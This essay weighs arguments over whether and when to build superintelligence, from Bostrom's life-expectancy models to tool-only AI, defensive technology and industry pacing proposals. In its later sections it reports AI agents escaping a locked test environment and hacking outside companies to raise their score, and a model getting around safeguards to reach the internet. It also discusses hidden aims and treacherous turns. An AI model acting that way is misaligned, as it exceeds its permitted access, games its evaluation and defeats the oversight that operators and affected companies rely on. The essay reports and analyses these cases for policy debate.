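How much that shortfall matters depends on what counts as the best future. A hundred billion people living in a common-sense utopia would use almost none of the 10^22 star systems within reach. Someone who adds up the value of every life could judge their future to be worth far less than 10% of what was possible, while someone who thinks value has a low upper limit would call it close to perfect.

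## Build superintelligence or forgo it

If the only choices are to build superintelligence or forgo it, the case for each depends on how bad the other looks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that building it would kill everyone, so they want governments to ban it. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die without it, and he calculates that even a very dangerous launch could lengthen people's lives on average.

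### Two ways for everyone to die

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarises the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in their 2025 book. Nations would forbid advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. He adds that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through its arrival. They don't need to say much about life under the ban to make their case, because almost any future is better than near-certain death for everyone.

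Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects everyone now alive to die within a few decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will also die without it.

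Yudkowsky and Soares use "everyone dies" to mean that humanity ends, while Bostrom uses it to mean that everyone now alive will eventually die, many of them leaving children and grandchildren. Someone would have to ignore those descendants to consider the two outcomes equally bad.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves possible future generations for later work. It also covers only "mundane" considerations, leaving out matters such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

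### How a 97% risk can lengthen life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that risk never rose, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

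Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − *x*) · 1,400 years on average, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A terrible gamble can still have a good average outcome. If launching superintelligence has a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately and a 4% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life, they get 56 years on average, which is more than the 40 they would get without it.

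The tolerable risk also depends on how much longer and better life becomes if the launch succeeds. Bostrom calculates the maximum tolerable risk for several cases.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. When readers objected to the number 1,400, Bostrom replied that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. He also said that the model leaves out many important factors, so it would be misleading to read it as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable.

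Even this model supports a ban if the danger is great enough. Someone who puts the risk at 99% should expect only 14 more years of life after a launch, while someone who puts it at 95% should expect 70. With only two options, these people would choose opposite policies because their estimates of a risk nobody can measure differ by four percentage points.

### When to launch

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's first timing model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the present rate. If *P*(*t*) is the risk after *t* years, a launch at that time gives people now alive an average of

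40(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) · (1 − *P*(*t*)) · 1,400 years.

The part before the plus sign is the time they live while waiting. The part after it is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

If the risk of failure starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of one-fortieth. But about one person in forty dies during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out. The best delay in this example is about eight months.

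If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50%, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which is well worth the deaths that occur during that year. The best delay is then 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Getting it down to 1% would take 37 years, and roughly 60% of the people now alive would have died by then. With that longer delay, people now alive would live another 570 years or so on average, compared with 910 if the launch came after 9.4 years.

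Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences one at a time. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, these preferences change the answer only moderately.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
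| Extra years matter less to people who already expect many | 8.4 years |

The best launch date is more sensitive to the pace of safety research. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best policy without discounting is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. With a 3% discount rate, the best policy is to wait 29 years. Very fast progress also favors an early launch, because the risk soon becomes small. The best launch date is latest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

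### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that during the pause, researchers can learn far more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors, and can use its abilities in their safety work. But he expects progress to slow down again because they will solve the easiest problems first.

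In one version of the model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, at 25% for the next year, and at 5% for five years after that. If AGI arrives with a 20% risk, a pause of 1.3 years cuts it to about 10.5%. Another 1.3 years would cut it only to 9.8%, so launching after the first pause is best in the model. If AGI would otherwise take five years to develop and the risk today is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk today is 80%, hurrying is no longer best.

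This advice relies on an assumption about how quickly safety work would progress on a finished system. Bostrom's own idea of the treacherous turn gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because a system that hid its aims could make researchers overestimate how much they were learning. In a related model that includes safety tests, the best policy is to launch when the evidence is favorable enough instead of on a fixed date. That helps only if the tests are informative and decision-makers would act on bad results.

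Someone must also be able to pause at the right time. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, which may not be enough for the pause his model recommends. If the United States and China are in a close race, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers are idle.

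He is much more wary of an open-ended international ban. Developers might move their work underground or to uncooperative states, and efforts to stop them could push the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary ban might also never end, which he would class as permanent stagnation. Each new group of decision-makers might, like the last, be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI might advance explosively once it was lifted.

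A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop work on hardware and algorithms. This is a good answer to the worry about a sudden jump, especially since the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers both computing infrastructure and algorithms. But a ban that works everywhere leaves nowhere for development to continue and needs stronger enforcement, so the objection does little to answer the worries about permanence and oppression.

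### Nothing between success and death

In all of Bostrom's models, launching superintelligence either gives everyone the same longer life expectancy or kills everyone. He varies the level of risk, the launch date, people's preferences, the results of tests and the death rate before launch, but he never includes an outcome between those two.

In his conclusions, Bostrom partly relaxes the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He notes that it might not, so people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than the models suggest. In a footnote, he adds that the risk in the models could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as the certain death of 97% of people.

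A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought this equivalence counted strongly against the paper. The reader argued that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the reader said, should think the gamble on superintelligence is worse, because the survivors of the killing could at least have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to regard killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He added that the killing would leave people with radically unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

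Adding a middle outcome can change the result considerably. Suppose that after a successful launch only a tenth of people get the new medicine, and the rest live another 40 years. The average remaining lifespan is then 176 years instead of 1,400, and the tolerable risk of universal death drops from 97% to 77%.

Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Another reader feared that the powerful would align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Let *s* be the probability of this, and suppose such a life lasts 1,400 years and is as bad as a successful one is good. The tolerable risk of death is then about 97% minus 2*s*, because each percentage point of *s* replaces a chance of a good life with an equal chance of a terrible one. If *s* is 10%, the tolerable risk falls to 77%. Someone else replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep servants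 once machines were better at everything, though a sadist could still keep them out of cruelty.

### A third path

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader raised a more general objection, calling the paper's central framing "a terribly false dichotomy". The reader, who had so far read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion, took the framing to mean that people either get a superintelligence that can solve nearly any problem or have no hope of becoming wiser, more capable or better coordinated. The reader argued that technology, including AI without the autonomy and generality of a superintelligence, could bring very ambitious benefits, and that each improvement in human judgement would make people less likely to take foolish risks later.

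The same reader allowed that there might be obstacles only a superintelligence could overcome, such as the spread of AI-made means of destruction. Bostrom considers a similar danger and finds that if nearly general AI doubled the death rate before deployment, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause would often be shorter. A third path could therefore make life worse than it is now.

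Suppose instead that it makes life longer, so that people who take it live another *L* years on average. Launching superintelligence then has to offer more than *L* expected years, instead of more than 40, and the tolerable risk becomes 1 − *L*/1,400.

| Years left on the third path, *L* | Tolerable risk of universal death |
|---|---|
| 40 (no improvement) | 97% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 700 | 50% |
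| 1,260 | 10% |

Even medicine that gave people another two centuries would lower the limit only to 86%. If the third path has a 20% chance of curing ageing and otherwise changes nothing, *L* is 312 and the limit is 78%. The limit would fall to 10% only if the third path provided nearly all the benefits expected from superintelligence. So the objection is right that an option is missing, but adding it barely changes the first result unless its benefits are very large.

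The third path is a poor substitute for the 1,400 years that superintelligence could bring, but it does more if people use it to prepare for a safer launch. With a 20% risk today, launching immediately gives people 1,120 years on average. Waiting 20 years at present death rates gives them at most 865, even if the wait eliminates the risk, because about 40% of them die first. If better medicine has already raised their life expectancy to 200 years, only about 10% die during the wait. The average is then about 1,270 years if the risk has fallen to 1%, and the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 13%.

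Bostrom's own results also support this. He models a case where the death rate drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 80%, the best pause grows from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 with a lower discount rate. Expecting better medicine could be enough to justify waiting. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could postpone the launch for 50 years with about as many deaths as in a ten-year wait today.

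Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people after death for later revival, would justify a longer wait. But he said that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation, although the technology might already work. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical progress, which gave him another reason to prefer a late pause. He added that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favor a much slower, more cautious pace.

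### Who counts and who decides

Counting future people changes the first result far more than adding a modest third path does. Suppose you value the survival of later generations as much as *F* extra years of life for each person now alive, and those generations would do equally well with or without superintelligence. Launching is then worthwhile if (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) is greater than 40 + *F*, so *x* must be below 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 1,400, meaning you value humanity's whole future about as much as the long lives of the present population, the limit is 49%. If *F* is 12,200, the limit is 10%.

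A supporter of building superintelligence can reply that humanity might die out without it. If the probability of that is *b*, the tolerable risk approaches *b* as *F* grows. Someone who cares mainly about future generations is then choosing between two risks of extinction, and the daily death toll hardly matters. Anyone who expects superintelligence to make those generations much happier would accept a higher risk.

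The timing advice leaves future people out. To test how much this matters, one reader reran the first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. The change delayed the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table.

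Bostrom defended his starting point by saying that governments care much more about existing citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic he was answering agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The reply is fair because even a modest concern for later generations leads to very different advice.

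The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI, calls the paper's support for rapid development "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper considers mostly people's well-being and hardly any of their other preferences. He guesses that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He cites no survey to support this, but few people have said they would accept a 95% risk.

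He also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, Bostrom can promote a fast launch and then say that he was only exploring one moral perspective. Jan Kulveit raised a similar concern on LessWrong, predicting that people would quote the surgery comparison in support of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, but maintained that when ethics is complicated it helps to analyse one part at a time. He states in the paper that it supports no particular policy, but he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without restricting the claim to existing people.

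Häggström's strongest point is that a company that launches superintelligence would choose for everyone, whereas heart patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

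The timing model shows why one person's choice can't substitute for another's, since the best launch date depends on how long each has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, someone with 10 years to live does best with a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone with 70 years to live does best with a launch after 14 years, when the risk is 11%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, would favor an earlier launch. But an earlier launch would expose many young people to a risk they had good reason to refuse.

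Kulveit had also objected that the paper leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that his analysis could inform the decision no matter who makes it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. That forecast may be realistic, but it leaves open whose preferred date a government should choose.

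## Proposed paths outside the binary

The reader who accused Bostrom of a false dichotomy wanted a path between superintelligence and stagnation but didn't design one. Others have proposed limiting what AI can do on its own, strengthening the world's defences against it, slowing its development, or postponing irreversible decisions. Each proposal contradicts at least one of the four claims in the binary framing, and each must withstand pressure from people who would gain by abandoning it.

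### Capable AI without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expects a large collection of AI services that together can do any task people want done, including developing new services. Other writers on superintelligence usually imagine a single mind with its own goals. Sotala (2020), in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a service as a system that performs a particular task, with limits on what it delivers, what it uses and how long it takes. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, science and engineering, but it would still qualify because it would stop once it had translated the document.

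Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service surveys the river, another draws up designs, a third looks for flaws in them, and a fourth estimates costs, while human engineers choose which design to build. Together the services may plan bridges far better than any human team. But none has the goal of getting a bridge built, so none gains by seizing the steel supply. Drexler adds that competing services can check one another's work and people can easily disrupt collusion between them.

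If Drexler is right, the build-or-forgo claim is false, because people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. The aligned-or-not claim also fits badly, since a collection of services has no single set of aims. He doesn't claim that services would be safe. Bad actors could use them, companies could make them addictive, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent.

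In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter design called "Scientist AI," which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their own uncertainty. Scientists could use the system in their research. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI system's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. It could also help researchers build superintelligence more safely.

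Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. Suppose a government asks it how likely a bank is to fail, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank probably survives, but if it is 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Both answers would be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives, and a system with hidden aims could choose the one that suited them. Bengio and colleagues would restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. They would also keep the training objective fixed and independent of interactions with the real world.

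The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, turns a similar idea into a political programme. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would let companies build systems with only one or two of these, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, which is intelligent but narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. To stop companies from combining all three, he proposes hard limits on computing power, tougher legal liability and comprehensive safety standards. This would require international cooperation, though he thinks less than one might expect. He leaves open the option of going further later, after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. Like Drexler and Bengio, he rejects the build-or-forgo claim.

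### Would agents push the tools aside?

Someone who wants to get rich has a reason to prefer an agent to a set of tools, because an agent could look for ways to make money day and night with hardly any supervision, while tools need instructions. Turning a tool into an agent may also be easy. A short program could ask a predictive system which action would most probably raise a company's profits, carry out the answer, report the result, and ask again. If companies that did this beat companies that didn't, competition would gradually weaken the restriction to tools until it disappeared.

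Drexler replies that companies have little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight needn't slow the work down. The delay depends on how often people have to decide. When designing a bridge, AI services might work for ten hours between decisions, so a manager who spends ten minutes on each one adds less than 2% to the time. When defending a network against a cyberattack, they might work for only one minute between decisions, and the same ten minutes would make the job take eleven times as long.

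Events since 2019 have partly gone against him. AI companies now compete to build general-purpose agents, and giving a system a bounded task does not guarantee that it will stay within bounds. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a bounded task, a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher.

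A law that binds every company is a better answer to competition than Drexler's, because no company gains an advantage by breaking a rule that regulators can enforce. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than most rules, since the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If their efficiency doubles every year, a company can get 32 times as much out of the same computing power after five years. Regulators would have to lower the limit by 97% to keep its effect constant, and they would have to monitor more companies as it fell.

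### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to prioritize speeding up technologies that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He also favors defenses that don't put a central authority in charge of everyone. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains the name of this approach as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

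Clean indoor air is an example. Suppose each person with a new airborne virus infects three others on average. If filters, ventilation and masks prevent 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to identify the virus or know whether a terrorist or an AI made it.

Buterin's approach, d/acc, rejects the catastrophe claim because the harm a misaligned AI can do depends partly on how well people have prepared. It also accounts for the danger that obedient AI will help a few people rule everyone else. It requires funding for things that benefit people who don't pay for them, such as research into vaccines nobody needs yet. The physicist Michael Nielsen finds d/acc more sensible than either unrestricted acceleration or AI "doomerism". But he notes that Buterin doesn't specify the market changes needed to fund it, such as an equivalent of a carbon price,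 which changes what is profitable to build.

Nielsen also explains why defence might fail. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple set of instructions, cheap to carry out, that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether something is such a recipe often depends on what defences already exist. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one, and missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever people build beforehand. An easily made machine that copies itself out of ordinary matter might be one. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to suppress the research that leads to it.

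In the virus example, people would have to prevent more than 90% of infections if each patient infected ten others instead of three, and almost 97% if each infected thirty. AI could help attackers create more contagious viruses faster than anyone can refit buildings. A supporter of d/acc can reply that most attackers won't have the worst possible weapon, so defences that stop ordinary attacks still save lives and gain time.

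Buterin's more drastic proposals for an emergency, according to the news site Coinlive's summary of his essay, are legal liability for those who build, supply or use AI and a global "soft pause" enforced through hardware. Chips would run only if several international bodies regularly signed their approval, and the bodies could not approve one company's chips without approving everyone's. By withholding their signatures, they could cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The pause might work against dangers that better locks and vaccines can't stop, but it fits awkwardly with a programme meant to avoid central control.

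### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the world to have time to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers, not just replace the steam engine. They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products and from getting people to use those products. Hospitals and courts change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, however quickly researchers invent new methods.

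In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim that people must either build superintelligence or forgo it, because they don't expect a moment at which somebody builds it and everything changes. They also reject the claim that an unaligned system would cause a catastrophe, because a capable system has little power unless people give it some. They argue that a system that badly misunderstood instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also doubt that making each model well behaved is the best way to prevent harm. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so an email filter can stop the fraud more effectively.

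They recommend a policy of resilience. Governments would collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers, and keep many independent safeguards so that no single failure would be disastrous. This works only if small failures come before large ones and leave people enough time to learn from them.

Several developments in 2026 made that harder to assume. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In October, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said that the model's successor, Mythos 5, had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. An automated evaluator gave feedback on each design, with no human input between rounds. An AI company can use such a model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts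 to adopt it. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, so slow adoption by customers did nothing to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people noticed the attack, investigated it and changed their safeguards, which is how resilience is supposed to work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The attack therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if later failures are also small enough to learn from.

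Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article from late 2025 with several *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future, but they doubt that this will happen. Their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is therefore largely about timing and capability, and resilience could prove inadequate if they are wrong about either.

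### Slowing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development across the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

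By September, Amodei was calling for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps and gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could cause harm that nobody had ordered.

1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
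2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

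Of the five paths, this one changes the binary framing least. Amodei still wants to build very powerful AI, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing its development infeasible and undesirable. But he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, arguing that how people build AI changes the risk. He thus denies that the build-or-forgo claim covers all the options that matter.

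In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman depart further from the framing. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, which contradicts the good-future claim. They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future. If they mean this, even a company whose business is building superintelligence does not consider forgoing it the worst outcome.

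Setting such limits requires a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is convenient but incomplete, because later training can make a model much better at hacking or planning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

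### What the companies paused

Both companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026. The table combines reports from Axios, Business Standard and NDTV Profit with Lotz's (2026) account of Anthropic's new rules in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

| When | Company | What it paused | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Training of its own models | The Hugging Face attack |
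| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model had got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment; no incident prompted it |
| From November | Anthropic | For 14 days after training, use of each model that advances the frontier to improve future models | To keep AI from building its successors too quickly |

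UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's six-week delay, dozens of engineers moved from improving models to security, monitoring and other safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

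The waiting period could have a larger effect. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each new model helps build the next and a cycle takes 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle only to 104 days. If AI later cut the work to ten days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days, and a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete only about four cycles a year, however fast its AI worked. The rule would therefore slow progress proportionally more as AI sped up the work. But older models could continue research during the wait, and a company might make larger improvements in each cycle.

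### Competition and verification

Everyone may be safer if all AI companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence to the others. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker counted four frontier models that Google had released between mid-October and the day of his announcement. OpenAI said publicly that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals meet comparable standards.

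Supporters of pacing answer that this is why they want laws and common standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. That works within one country if its government agrees. But President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary that also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's conditions give China some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. China has little to gain from agreeing to a slowdown if it expects to stay behind. The two countries did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting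 AI incidents.

Companies and governments also need to know whether others are keeping their promises. Inspectors can find a giant data center more easily than a new algorithm tested on a small one. Evaluators working inside AI companies could help with both. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can enforce their conclusions, since a company could satisfy the letter of a rule by writing a reassuring report.

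Another objection is that the people proposing to set the pace have a stake in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint, and he argues that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough, but giving the decision to a regulator doesn't solve the problem. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow might also protect those companies from new competitors. Exempting small developers until they train powerful models would reduce this danger, but the regulator could still be captured.

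### Keeping many futures within reach

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, would decide what to do with its potential. It would last longer than any pause the companies have tried, perhaps for centuries. Not everyone would have to become a philosopher, and people could go on curing diseases and improving their lives while avoiding irreversible decisions.

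MacAskill's concept of viatopia has a similar aim. Viatopia is a state of the world from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It may be a sensible goal even for people who disagree about which utopia they want, because it keeps different futures within reach.

Ord and MacAskill both deny the claim that aligned AI would bring a good future, since people could have perfectly obedient AI and still choose badly. They also think the future may depend on the first choice that later generations can't undo, such as who owns the stars, rather than on what happens when somebody builds superintelligence, as the binary framing assumes. A treaty might, for example, allow companies to mine asteroids but forbid anyone to claim another star system until a later generation has agreed on terms.

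A society like this needs a low risk of extinction and power spread widely enough that nobody can end the discussion. These requirements may conflict. If Nielsen's recipes for ruin exist, spreading power widely also gives many people the chance to destroy everything. A government strong enough to prevent that may also be strong enough to decide everyone's future.

The best reply is to restrict as little as possible and to divide the authority to impose restrictions. A few specific technologies might need worldwide control, and several independent bodies could each have a veto over irreversible steps but no say over ordinary life. That would ease the conflict without removing it. A veto can also have irreversible effects, because someone who dies while a council delays a medical technology will not benefit when the council approves it.

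### Only a temporary stop?

A defender of the binary framing can grant that all these paths are possible and still expect them to end with somebody building a superintelligence that is either aligned or not. On this view, tools will turn into agents, attackers will find a way round the defences, pauses will end, and even a society that reflects for centuries will eventually have to decide. Some supporters of these paths partly agree. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to help build superintelligence, and Aguirre, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, writes of choosing not to let machines supplant humanity "at least for a while".

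Nobody can prove that a limit will last forever, but people can look for signs that it is getting stronger or weaker, such as changes in the cost of breaking it. If a dangerous system costs $10 billion to build today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $10 million in ten years, and far more groups will be able to afford it. The limit would look more stable if the cost stopped falling, or if defences improved faster than the cost fell.

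Inspectors could also test whether they can catch cheats by having one team secretly set up training runs in unmarked buildings while another tries to find them. Finding 19 out of 20 would be encouraging, while finding 5 would suggest that a treaty would depend mostly on trust. Evidence for Drexler's services could come from the market. If companies that require human approval for important decisions keep their customers for years against rivals that don't, agents may not have the advantage that critics expect.

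Limits are tested hardest when people lose something by keeping to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted some losses, but their pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. There would be much stronger evidence that people will keep to limits if a company held back a finished model for a year while a rival sold a better one, or if a government shut down its own secret project after foreign inspectors found it.

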